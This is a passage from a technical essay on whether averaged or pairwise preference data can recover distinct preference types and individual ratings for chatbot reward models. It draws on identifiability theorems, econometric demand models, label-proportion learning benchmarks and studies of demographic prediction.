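Five responses give one more equation than there are unknowns, while four give too few. Having enough equations doesn't prove that the solution is unique, because equations that multiply unknowns together can have several solutions, just as $x^2=4$ has two.

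Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that five responses are enough, with rare exceptions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Clear the fractions, which turns the equations into polynomials.
2. Pick one particular population with five responses and solve its equations by computer. There are exactly two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with the labels A and B swapped.
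3. Apply a theorem from algebraic geometry, which implies that almost every other population also has exactly two solutions.
4. Add further responses one at a time. Each brings only two new unknowns, and its shares against the earlier responses determine both.

The result is called generic identifiability because the shares determine the mixture for every population outside a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume among the possible parameter values. The same method shows that four responses are enough if users pick the best of three or rank the whole list.

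### The exceptions

One exception is the earlier puzzle about terse answers and jokes. Suppose one response is terse, one contains jokes and the rest are ordinary. Users who like a style choose it over an ordinary response 90% of the time, and users who dislike it do so 10% of the time. In one population, half the users like both styles and half dislike both. In another, half like only terse answers and half like only jokes. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, however many ordinary responses the company adds. Zhang and colleagues give a general version of this example and suggest that practitioners may reasonably assume such cases don't occur.

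Populations close to an exception are harder to dismiss. If the population splits 51% to 49% instead of evenly, the response with jokes beats an ordinary one 50.8% of the time when the same users like both styles, and 49.2% when different users do. With 4,000 comparisons of a pair, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so this gap of 1.6 points is only two standard errors. A population in which types A and B have the same rewards is also an exception, because any value of $\pi$ fits the data equally well.

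### More types and longer rankings

For three or more types, much less is settled about what pairwise shares can identify. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that many cases remain open. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) gives a counterexample with three equally common types, in a simpler model where each answer reveals the exact gap between two rewards. The same kind of example works for Bradley–Terry choices. In one population, each third of users has a different favourite among three styles, worth 1 unit of reward more than the other two. In another, each third dislikes a different style, worth 1 unit less than the other two. In both populations, for any two styles, a third of users lean one way, a third lean the other way by the same amount, and a third are indifferent, so every pair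 splits 50–50.

Rankings contain more information than separate comparisons, because all the comparisons a ranking implies come from the same person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, the user picks responses one at a time, choosing among those that remain with probability proportional to each response's $a_j$. The order of the picks is the ranking.

Even complete rankings have a limit. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of $k$ types over $n$ items is not identifiable once $k\ge (n+1)/2$. Two types therefore require at least four responses, three types at least six, and four types at least eight. Their proof leads to examples like this one with three responses, where every user likes the other two equally:

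| | Chance that a user ranks response X first |
|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% for a fifth of users, 60% for the rest |
| Population 2 | 40% for seven-tenths of users, 80% for the rest |

Both populations rank X first 52% of the time, second 29% and last 19%, and each complete ranking is as common in one population as in the other. Pairwise shares can be computed from the frequencies of the complete rankings, so they can't distinguish the two populations either.

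This limit applies to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a mixture of $k$ types over $n\ge 6$ responses is generically identifiable if $k\le\lfloor (n-2)/2\rfloor!$. This bound allows two types for six responses, six for eight, and 24 for ten, so a mixture of six types over ten responses exceeds the strict limit but falls within the generic one. Neither guarantee covers an earlier study that sorted Irish voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

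In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) proved that two types are strictly identifiable from the shares of users who pick each response from menus of two, three and four. These shares are group averages, and no user has to answer twice. This format is more practical than the frequencies of complete rankings, which few companies would publish. A company that can choose what to ask would do better with such menus than with pairs alone.

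Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, apply the Plackett–Luce limit to chatbot responses. In their simulation with known types, a small language model trained on pairs sorted the examples no better than chance when there were three or four types, but did much better with longer rankings. To lengthen the rankings, they generate extra responses and place them below the ones people ranked. They prove identifiability for a setting where any response, including a generated one, can appear in the ranked part. But their procedure always puts the generated responses at the bottom without asking anyone, so two populations that produced identical rankings before still produce identical rankings afterwards. The 4.6% improvement they report from longer rankings may be useful, but it can't come from new information about the annotators.

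All these theorems concern a fixed list of items, but a reward model has to score any response. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) extends the Plackett–Luce results to reward functions over a robot's possible movements. If two mixtures of reward functions differ, they differ on some set of movements small enough to ask about, so an analyst who could ask about every such set would notice the difference.

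### Recovering tastes from market shares

Economists can recover a whole distribution of tastes from market shares, without fixing the number of types. Suppose a chatbot offers each user a more thorough answer that takes longer, and the company varies the wait at random:

| Extra wait | Users who accept |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 90% |
| 10 seconds | 60% |
| 30 seconds | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 10% |

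If each user has a longest wait they will accept, then 30% of users have a limit between 5 and 10 seconds and 40% have one between 30 and 60 seconds. The company has found an impatient group and a patient one, although each user answered only once. If it had offered only the 30-second wait, it would have learned only that half of users accept that wait.

Models of demand for products such as cars do the same with several characteristics at once. In the model that Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published in 1995, the value of product $j$ to person $i$ is

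$$u_{ij}=x_j\cdot\beta_i+\xi_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $x_j$ lists the product's measured characteristics, including price, and $\beta_i$ holds the person's tastes for them. The term $\xi_j$ is quality that the analyst can't measure, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the person's liking for that particular product. Each person buys whatever is worth most to them.

Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, give conditions under which market shares determine the distribution of $\beta_i$. A market share is the fraction of people whose tastes lie on one side of a boundary, and changing the products moves the boundary. With enough boundaries at different angles, the analyst can reconstruct the distribution, much as a CT scanner reconstructs an image of the body from X-rays.

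The two most important conditions are that the distribution of tastes is the same in every market and that the products' characteristics vary enough for reasons unrelated to tastes. Price can depend on unmeasured quality if the analyst has an outside source of variation in price. Dunker and colleagues also rely on extreme values of the characteristics when the model includes $\varepsilon_{ij}$, but not when people care only about characteristics.

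In *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, Allen and Rehbeck (2020) do not need extreme values. They use only the average demand for each product, without data on which products people choose together. But they assume that people's tastes for characteristics are independent of their other reasons for liking a product, and that each measured characteristic affects the appeal of only one product. Their method recovers the mean, variance and higher moments of the tastes. If those moments determine the whole distribution, as they do for a normal distribution, the method recovers that too.

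Market shares, like split votes, combine disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own choices. To measure persistent disagreement, the analyst has to assume how inconsistent each person is and remove the variation this causes.

### Why the estimates converge slowly

The wavering is hard to remove because it blurs the distribution of tastes, and fine detail disappears first. Suppose users compare a thorough response with a short one under the Bradley–Terry model. One population has two camps of equal size. The first camp's reward for the thorough response is 1 higher than for the short one, so it picks the thorough response 73% of the time. The second camp's is 1 lower, so it picks the thorough response 27% of the time. In another population, the reward differences follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance, so most people are near the middle. The company again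 varies the wait, which lowers the reward of the thorough response by the same known amount for everyone.

The shares who accept in these two populations differ by at most 0.7 percentage points at any wait. At the most informative wait, about 31% of the two-camp population accept, compared with 30.3% of the other. The company would need roughly 20,000 answers at that wait for the gap to equal two standard errors, which is a lot of data for deciding whether to build two versions of a chatbot or one that adjusts gradually.

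For most familiar statistics, four times as much data halves the error. Escanciano (2018), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, proved that standard estimators can't achieve this rate for some features of the taste distribution, even when unlimited data would determine them. One such feature is the share of people whose taste for something exceeds a given level. The proof covers many models, including the mixed logit, in which each person's choices follow a logit formula with their own tastes. Dunker and colleagues similarly call the density of tastes "only weakly identified", and suspect that this contributes to the numerical problems economists often have with such models.

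### How this fits with the impossibility proofs

The theorems above don't contradict the impossibility proofs, because the theorems make stronger assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues allowed any choice behaviour and asked what can be learned from one split vote, so they had a single equation and no formula connecting it to others. Shirali and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry formula but allowed many types, and their hardest populations split exactly 50–50 on every pair, a pattern the 2022 theorem excludes. Where that theorem applies, both types' rewards and shares can be recovered. They can then be used to calculate the average reward difference, which Shirali and colleagues proved can't be learned in general.

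The positive results for pairs therefore depend on a known choice model, few types, enough responses and a population that isn't one of the exceptions. All four conditions are doubtful for chatbot responses, though to different degrees.

The choice model is the weakest point, because much of the information about types comes from its exact shape. Suppose all users have the same preferences but click at random one time in ten. Their choice shares would be identical to those of a population in which nobody clicks at random but 10% of people are indifferent between all responses. Solving the equations would then give a precise estimate of a type that doesn't exist. Menus also raise the red bus–blue bus paradox. If users split evenly between a terse answer and one with jokes, adding a near copy of the joke answer should barely affect the terse answer's share, but a Plackett–Luce model with one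 type predicts that it falls from 50% to 33%. Chatbots often produce such near copies when asked for several responses.

There is evidence that the types in a fitted mixture need not be types of people. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare every pair from lists of 50 items. They fitted a Bradley–Terry mixture, with a term for random choices, to each model's answers. When the question was which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, the mixture had the equivalent of 4.1 equally common types for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 4.5 for Qwen 2.5 14B, even though each set of answers came from a single model and the questions have correct answers. For human judgments about whom a runaway car should hit, the figure was 2.6. Some of that is surely disagreement between people, but we can't tell how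 much from answers that aren't linked to the people who gave them.

The number of types is also unknown in practice. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four types well in simulated data that followed their model exactly, but did worse with five. If tastes vary continuously across a population, there is no correct number of types, and a mixture with a few types can only approximate the population.

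The requirement for enough responses is easier to meet, but few existing datasets meet it. For two types, the 2022 theorem uses all ten comparisons among five responses to the same prompt. MultiPref, a public dataset of human comparisons, has 9,413 pairs over about 5,300 prompts, or fewer than two per prompt, with four annotators per pair on average. Even if a company solved the equations for every prompt, it might be unable to match the types across prompts, since the 60% in one 60–40 split may not be the same people as the 60% in another. It could instead describe responses by features such as length and tone, as economists do with products, and assume that tastes for these features stay the same across prompts. That assumption may not hold, since the same person may want a short recipe and a detailed explanation of a contract.

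Group averages could help here, because if types A and B have the same rewards in every deployment and only their shares differ, each new deployment adds a full set of equations but only one unknown. With four responses, two deployments give 12 equations for 8 unknowns. Counting equations again doesn't prove that the mix can be recovered, and the argument fails if customers choose responses to suit their users, because the available responses would then depend on users' tastes. Showing users randomly chosen responses within each deployment would avoid this problem.

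Finally, the exceptions have measure zero, but they include perfectly balanced disagreement and complete agreement. A developer is likely to care about populations close to either one.

### Methods that aim for the distribution

Some methods for training language models try to reproduce a group's mix of preferences without identifying the real preference types. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that rank one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer a response, reward models with 60% of the weight should rank it higher. The developer then trains one chatbot on each reward model, and can show users several answers, let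 them pick a chatbot, or sample chatbots in proportion to their weights.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is of order $1/\varepsilon$ can reduce the mean squared error in the shares to $\varepsilon$, however large the population is. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their practical method therefore trains reward models one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models based on Llama-3-8B matched the annotators' shares better than any single model that outputs a definite preference for every pair. This is a fairly weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model outputs probabilities and so could also predict a 60% share, though without representing any disagreement.

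More than one ensemble can fit the same pairwise shares. Suppose each pair among responses A, B and C splits 50–50. An ensemble of two equally weighted reward models, one ranking the responses A, B, C and the other C, B, A, is perfectly calibrated. An equally weighted pair with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B is too. B is nobody's favourite in the first ensemble but the favourite of half the population in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated ensemble, since they regard the true distribution as impossible to recover from pairwise shares. The 2022 theorem doesn't help them, because each of their reward models always gives the same answer to a given comparison and they don't limit the number of types.

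The choice of ensemble may not matter much for sampling answers in proportion to public opinion on a pair. It matters more when users pick a chatbot that suits them, because the ensemble may not include the one they want. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models with little loss of calibration. This helps developers exclude harmful outliers, but it also means that a well-calibrated ensemble can lack the views of a small, unusual minority.

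Group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) needs more information about what people think. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, have the model first choose a "belief", such as an answer to a survey question, and then write a response that expresses it. If $b$ is the belief, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_b P(b\mid x)\,P(y\mid b,x).$$

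One part of the training loss moves $P(b\mid x)$ towards the known share of each belief in the group. The other uses DPO to teach the model which response fits each belief, so people with opposite beliefs no longer give conflicting training signals about the same response.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, using Amazon film reviews and synthetic conversations based on survey results from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Ordinary DPO moved the models away from the target shares and made them worse at preferring minority responses, while GDPO moved them closer to the targets. But GDPO takes the shares as given, so it doesn't have to infer any types. The shares also describe only one question at a time. If half of a country supports each of two policies, a model that draws a new belief for each question will support both in a quarter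 of cases, whether the same people support both or nobody does.

### Who holds which preferences

Suppose all the assumptions hold, and a company learns that 60% of its users are type A, who want terse answers, and 40% are type B, who want detail. It could then train an excellent reward model for each type, but it wouldn't know which one suits a new user. Knowing the user's deployment would help only if the mix there differed from the overall mix, and would reveal the user's type only if everyone there were the same type. The company could start to learn each user's type by asking a few questions, but the answers would be individual feedback.

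## Tests in which individual labels were held back

To test whether a method can recover individual answers from averages, researchers hide the individual answers in a dataset during training, then use them to check the predictions. The result is easier to interpret alongside those of a null model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, and an oracle, which trains on the individual answers. A method that barely beats the null model has learned little about how people differ. If it comes close to the oracle, hiding the answers reduced accuracy only slightly, though the oracle itself may often be wrong about individuals. Researchers have run tests of this general kind on simulated clicks, votes, party registrations, images and sentences, but apparently not on different people's ratings of chatbot responses.

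### Simulated clicks

Wager and colleagues compared their three estimators on simulated data, where they knew the true probability of satisfaction for each of 15 behaviours. Each simulation had 500 search results, with either 5 or 100 clicks per result and a noisy human rating of each result's quality.

With 5 clicks per result, EM and the method of moments both came reasonably close to the true values, while the direct approach badly understated the differences between behaviours. EM exaggerated these differences when it used the human ratings only as a starting point, so it had to use them throughout. With 100 clicks, EM did well either way, but the method of moments gave impossible probabilities for 10 of the 15 behaviours.

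The extra clicks hurt the method of moments because they reduced the sampling noise that had been keeping its estimates stable. If a behaviour accounts for one click in 15, its observed share is typically off by 11 percentage points with 5 clicks and by 2.5 points with 100. The stabilising effect is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it was twenty times weaker with 100 clicks than with 5. Many chatbot deployments would have more than 100 users, so a company would probably face this problem.

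The simulated clicks followed the model exactly, so they test the estimators but not the assumption that satisfied users behave alike in every group. For the real clicks that motivated the work, Wager and colleagues had no individual labels to check their estimates against. They could only point out that the estimates for separate behaviours fell along smooth curves, which suggests a real pattern but doesn't prove that it reflects satisfaction.

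### How soft labels flatten differences

The failure of the direct approach is especially relevant to reward models, because a developer who has only averages might well start by copying each group's average onto its members and training on the result. If the model's assumptions hold and groups are equally large, we can calculate how much this flattens the differences. Let $\pi$ be overall satisfaction, $\rho(k)$ the true probability that a user who shows behaviour $k$ is satisfied, and $\hat\rho(k)$ the direct estimate. With unlimited data,

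$$\hat\rho(k)-\pi=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_g)}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\big(\rho(k)-\pi\big).$$

The fraction is the share of all variation in satisfaction that lies between groups. It equals 1 only if every group is unanimous and is close to 0 if all groups are about equally satisfied. For the earlier countries with 80% and 20% satisfaction, it is 0.36, so the direct approach gives a gap of only 18 points between users who thank the chatbot and users who leave without thanks, when the true gap is 51. The groups in the simulation differed less, so the fraction there is about one-sixth.

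The same thing happens with characteristics such as age. In the two equally large deployments, older users make up 20% of one and 60% of the other. Suppose that 60% of older users and 40% of younger ones approve in both. A reward model trained with the user's age as an input and the deployment's approval rate as the target learns that 50% of older users and 47% of younger ones approve, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 3. The neighborhood model gives the same estimates, and more data won't change them.

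Ordinary reward model training also averages feedback. Kagrecha and colleagues show that the loss functions in many major open-source projects in effect reduce graded feedback to two or three levels and then average it. This doesn't cause the flattening described here as long as the model's only input is the prompt and response, because the average rating is then the intended target. The flattening starts when the developer adds facts about users to the input and expects the model to learn how their preferences differ.

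### Votes in the 1984 US election

Wager and colleagues also tested their method on an exit poll from the 1984 presidential election between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. The data covered 8,082 voters in 42 states, with a median of about 130 voters per state. The team gave the methods each voter's income band, race and connection to a labour union, but only the share of votes for Reagan in each state. They repeatedly trained the methods on 21 states chosen at random and predicted individual votes in the other 21.

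| | Null model | Direct approach | EM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses | 41% | 39% | 33% | 31% |
| Root mean squared error | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

EM achieved 8 of the 10 points of improvement that individual votes made possible, and the direct approach achieved 2. Much of the difference came from flattening. About 59% of these voters chose Reagan, and the direct approach pulled every estimate towards that figure, so it rarely predicted a vote for Mondale. Across the 45 combinations of income, race and union connection, its estimates typically differed from the oracle's by 28 points, compared with 14 for EM. The team left the method of moments out of the results because it "did not work at all here".

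This is encouraging because EM worked in this case even though the key assumption was almost certainly false. The assumption requires Mondale's voters to have the same mix of race, income and union membership in every state, but a Mondale voter in Mississippi was surely more likely to be Black than one in Vermont. However, the test was easier than most real applications because the characteristics and the averages came from the same voters. A company that combined approval rates with a separate survey of its users would not have this advantage.

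For personalization, the oracle's 31% error rate matters more than how closely EM matched it. The oracle learned from thousands of individual votes and still made that many errors on new voters, because people with the same income, race and union connection often voted differently. The test shows that averages can be enough to approximate a conditional mean, but not that they are enough to infer a personal preference those characteristics don't predict.

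### Party registration in Miami

The election test used a record for each voter. McCartan and Kuriwaki tested the harder case in which the analyst knows only the make-up of each group. They first simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 precincts, with two categories of people and three covariates that affected both a precinct's make-up and its residents' behaviour.

| Method | Typical error without covariates | Typical error with covariates |
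|---|---|---|
| Goodman's linear regression | 5.4 points | 1.4 points |
| King's 1997 model | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| McCartan and Kuriwaki's method | not reported | 1.3 points |

Controlling for the right covariates made far more difference than the choice among these methods. The choice mattered more for measuring uncertainty. The 95% intervals from King's model with covariates contained the truth 74% of the time, even though the simulation drew its data from that model, while the new method's intervals contained it 99% of the time. In a wider set of simulations, adding covariates hardly increased the error, but dividing people into ten categories instead of two increased it substantially. A company that wanted approval rates for many narrow groups of users would face the same difficulty.

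These simulations satisfied coarsening at random by design. For a test without that guarantee, McCartan and Kuriwaki used data from 1,759 precincts in the Miami area. Florida's voter records list both race and party, so the true share of Republicans among each racial group's party registrants is known. They estimated these shares from precinct averages alone.

A regression without covariates overestimated the Republican share by 9 points for both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative shares for Black and Asian voters. Adding covariates such as age, income, past election results and Cuban origin reduced the error to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters, a small group in Miami, improved by more than 10 points but remained imprecise. All four confidence intervals contained the true share.

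Cuban origin was an obvious covariate to include because political observers already knew that Cuban Americans lean Republican. In neighbourhoods where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. A chatbot company would need similar knowledge of why the same kind of user rates a product differently from one deployment to another, and it might not realise that it had left out a relevant covariate.

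Estimates for single precincts were less accurate, with typical errors of 7 points for white voters, 10 for Hispanic voters and 14 for Asian voters. These precinct estimates are the closest parallel to estimating how older users in one customer's deployment rate a response. But the test covered only group rates, not predictions of an individual's party.

### Images in random bags

Researchers usually test methods for learning from label proportions on single examples, which makes their results look closer to recovering individual preferences. Busa-Fekete and colleagues shuffled four datasets into random bags of 1 to 512 examples and replaced the labels in each bag with their average. The tasks were to tell odd from even handwritten digits, animals from machines in small photographs, particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons from those that don't, and people who earn more than $50,000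 a year from those who earn less.

Their corrected loss had the highest accuracy at every bag size, and its advantage over earlier methods grew as the bags got larger. With bags of 64, all the methods they tested were right more than 80% of the time on the photographs and more than 65% on the particle data. Always guessing "animal" would be right 60% of the time on the photographs, so the models learned a good deal about single images from the averages.

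Tasks with more classes can be much harder. In *Fast learning from label proportions with small bags* (2021), sorting the same photographs into their original ten classes became about 5% less accurate each time the bag size doubled, from 2 up to 128. *Learning from Label Proportions with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports results for a neural-network version of proportion matching at four bag sizes:

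| Task | Accuracy with the smallest bags | Accuracy with the largest bags | Accuracy with individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Ten kinds of object | 80.3% | 17.1% | 90.7% |
| 100 kinds of object | 46.8% | 1.0% | 64.3% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% of the time with 100, so the method learned almost nothing about the 100 kinds of object when the bags were largest. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only a little because the digits are easy to tell apart.

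These benchmarks may overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers used individual labels to make some of the training choices. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report accuracy for the learning rate that did best on the individually labelled test data. In their earlier paper, from 2023, they report the best accuracy from any round of training, because accuracy fell slightly when training continued. A company with only group averages could not choose the learning rate or the stopping point this way.

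A company with random bags could hold some of them back, estimate individual error from their averages, and use the estimates to choose among reward models. The 2023 paper tested this kind of estimate on handwritten digits in bags of 32. Over 200 rounds of training, the estimate closely followed the true loss, although it was noisier. The newer correction suits large bags better. In a simple simulated problem, its variance stayed almost constant up to bags of 128.

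Image tests can show only a limited amount about people, partly because a picture almost determines its own label. A classifier trained on individual labels identifies more than 99% of handwritten digits, so recovering the conditional mean nearly recovers every label. The election oracle, by contrast, was right only 69% of the time. The income task concerns people, but income is a fact about a person, not a preference.

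The other difference is that the examples were grouped at random. Ma and colleagues also grouped examples by their features, which is closer to how countries or deployments divide people, and found that methods designed for random groups performed worse. Their own method, which relies on a weaker assumption, was less affected.

### Splitting a response into sentences

The closest published test in language-model training uses groups of sentences rather than groups of people. *FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as a group, or "bag", and its sentences as the individual examples. It trains a model on labels for whole responses, then compares the model's scores for single sentences with human or constructed sentence labels. The method also uses information about each sentence, such as its similarity to the question or source text.

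The team used six datasets covering question answering, retrieval, summarization and mathematical reasoning. For five of them, the main measure was the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good sentence above a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring would give 0.5. In the table, "responses only" means training on response labels without the hints.

| Task | What the response label reflects | Responses only | FRACTAL | Sentence labels | Share of possible gain over chance |
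|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage (MultiSpanQA) | Best sentence | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 | 80% |
| Judging relevance in answers (QA-Feedback) | Average sentence | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.652 | 24% |
| Finding unsupported sentences (AquaMuSe) | Worst sentence | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 | 83% |
| Finding unsupported sentences (WikiCatSum) | Worst sentence | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 | 43% |
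| Finding wrong steps in mathematics (PRM800K) | Worst step | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 61% |

The last column divides FRACTAL's improvement over 0.5 by the improvement over 0.5 of a model trained on sentence labels. This measure is less favorable to FRACTAL than the paper's own summary, which divides the raw scores. By the paper's method, FRACTAL reaches 82% of full performance on QA-Feedback, but random guessing would reach 77%. On the sixth dataset, FiRA, which rates relevance from 0 to 4, FRACTAL's average error was 0.293, compared with 0.283 for a model trained on sentence labels.

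Only QA-Feedback treats the response label as reflecting an average, and it has the weakest result. FRACTAL scored 0.537 on it, almost the same as the 0.535 from measuring how similar each sentence was to the source passage. In the other datasets, the response label sometimes determines every sentence's label. For example, if a solution is correct only when all its steps are correct, the label "correct" means that every step is correct. An approval rate determines every individual rating only when it is 0% or 100%.

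QA-Feedback was also difficult because people had compared two whole answers, and the method assumed that they preferred the one with the higher average sentence score. A model trained this way without hints predicted their choices only 55% of the time. Besides the relevance of individual sentences, people presumably cared about other things, such as whether the answer was correct and complete.

On this dataset, a small number of sentence labels helped more than many response labels. Training on 20% of the sentence labels alone gave a score of 0.576, and adding the response-level preferences and hints raised it only to 0.585. On WikiCatSum, adding the response-level data to 20% of the sentence labels lowered the score from 0.773 to 0.662.

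Makhija and colleagues then used FRACTAL's sentence scores as rewards for training language models. On mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 18.9% with response-level rewards to 24.2%. On QA-Feedback, answers matched the reference texts slightly better, but the language model Claude 3 Opus judged the answers from ordinary preference training more relevant for 63% of questions.

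FRACTAL therefore shows that a reward model can sometimes learn which part of a response accounts for its rating. Inferring individual preferences from a group's rating is different because the developer can read every sentence in a response but usually can't see every rater in a group. A sentence's relevance depends mostly on its words and the question, so a model that learns to recognize relevance can do so in new sentences, but two people with identical profiles may still want opposite things. The hints don't carry over easily either, since nothing in a user's profile shows their preference as directly as a sentence's wording shows its relevance. A response label can also come from a single rater, and dividing that rating among sentences gives no information about what anyone else would prefer.

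### The missing test with human raters

Public datasets such as PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment record which person gave each piece of feedback on AI responses. A researcher could replace each person's feedback with the average for their country or age group, train a reward model on those averages, and check its predictions against the original feedback. A brief literature search found no study that had done this, although one may exist.

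Such a test would need an oracle that can model individual people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a suitable model, which learns features that people may care about from many individuals' comparisons, then uses a new user's own answers to estimate how much weight that user gives each feature. With an oracle given only each rater's age and country, the test would measure how well averages recover a conditional mean. Using this model instead would also show how much of each person's taste the averages leave out.

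The researcher should group the raters both at random and by country. Random groups would test whether methods for learning from label proportions (LLP) work on opinions as well as on images, and country groups would test what happens when groups differ in ways that the model's inputs don't capture. Raters in these datasets may also have judged different responses, so a gap between two countries' averages could reflect those responses rather than a difference in taste. The researcher should choose every training setting using held-out averages and look at the individual answers only once, at the end.

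## How well demographic groups predict individual ratings

Even a perfect estimate of older users' average preference may describe few of them well. In the 1984 exit poll, the oracle was still wrong about 31% of new votes. Some studies of people who rate online comments and chatbot responses find that demographic groups barely help to predict individual ratings, while others find clear differences between groups.

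### Toxicity ratings from 5,002 people

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 judgments from 5,002 Americans about whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a neural network with a shared part that processed each comment and a separate output layer for each person. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so that the network could learn, for example, how women's ratings tended to differ from men's. In a third version, they shuffled people among the groups at random to check whether any gain came from demographics or just from the extra layers.

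| Raters | Baseline | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The scores are macro F1, which measures accuracy from 0 to 100 and weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally. Grouping people by gender, age, education or sexual orientation produced no significant gain over either alternative.

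This experiment tests whether demographic groups improve the predictions of a baseline model trained on about 17 of each person's own ratings. Those ratings may already reflect whatever the person's age or gender would have revealed. A developer who has only group averages needs to know how well groups predict without those ratings.

### Predicting people the model has never seen

*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, comes closer to answering this. It combines five datasets in which 2,614 Americans gave 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model, with the same kind of output layer that reward models use. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number,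 or both.

When the same people appeared in the training and test data, demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. When the people in the test data were new, attributes barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

Demographic attributes probably helped the model predict ratings because an unusual profile can identify an individual. They helped most with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. They gave no consistent gain for people with common profiles, such as the 86 white women in their fifties in the sentiment data who had some college education or an associate's degree. The model had apparently learned how particular people rate and very little about how demographic groups rate.

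Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with two other ways to describe a rater: a sample of the person's past answers, and a "value profile", which is a short description of the person's values that a language model wrote after reading those answers. They trained on half the raters, tested on the other half, and measured how much each description reduced the error in the predicted probabilities.

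Past answers were the most informative on all four larger datasets, and value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those answers. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement. On a survey of American political opinions, however, party and ideology predicted answers well, and demographics did better than value profiles.

### Groups that rate differently

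Studies that compare group averages, however, do find differences between demographic groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men found the responses less toxic and stereotyped than women did. Conservatives found them more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both qualities than White participants did.

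The paper expresses these differences as percentages, such as 18% less toxic for men and 58% more sensitive for Black participants. The regression results in an extended version (2025) show that these percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men agreed. Similarly, 58% higher odds would raise a 50% rate of agreement to 61%.

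Seven of the 70 demographic effects in these regressions were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, but several of the seven were too strong to attribute to it. None of the five differences between Germany and the United States was significant, so a company with only country averages would have learned little from them.

People also disagreed a lot within each group. The team calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

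Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models separately on different groups' feedback and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. All three differences were significant, though fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's feedback.

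Models trained on feedback from more generous raters were less emotionally aware, perhaps because training on lenient ratings changes a model less. But the team did not ask the groups to rate the new models, so we don't know whether women, for example, would prefer the one trained on women's feedback.

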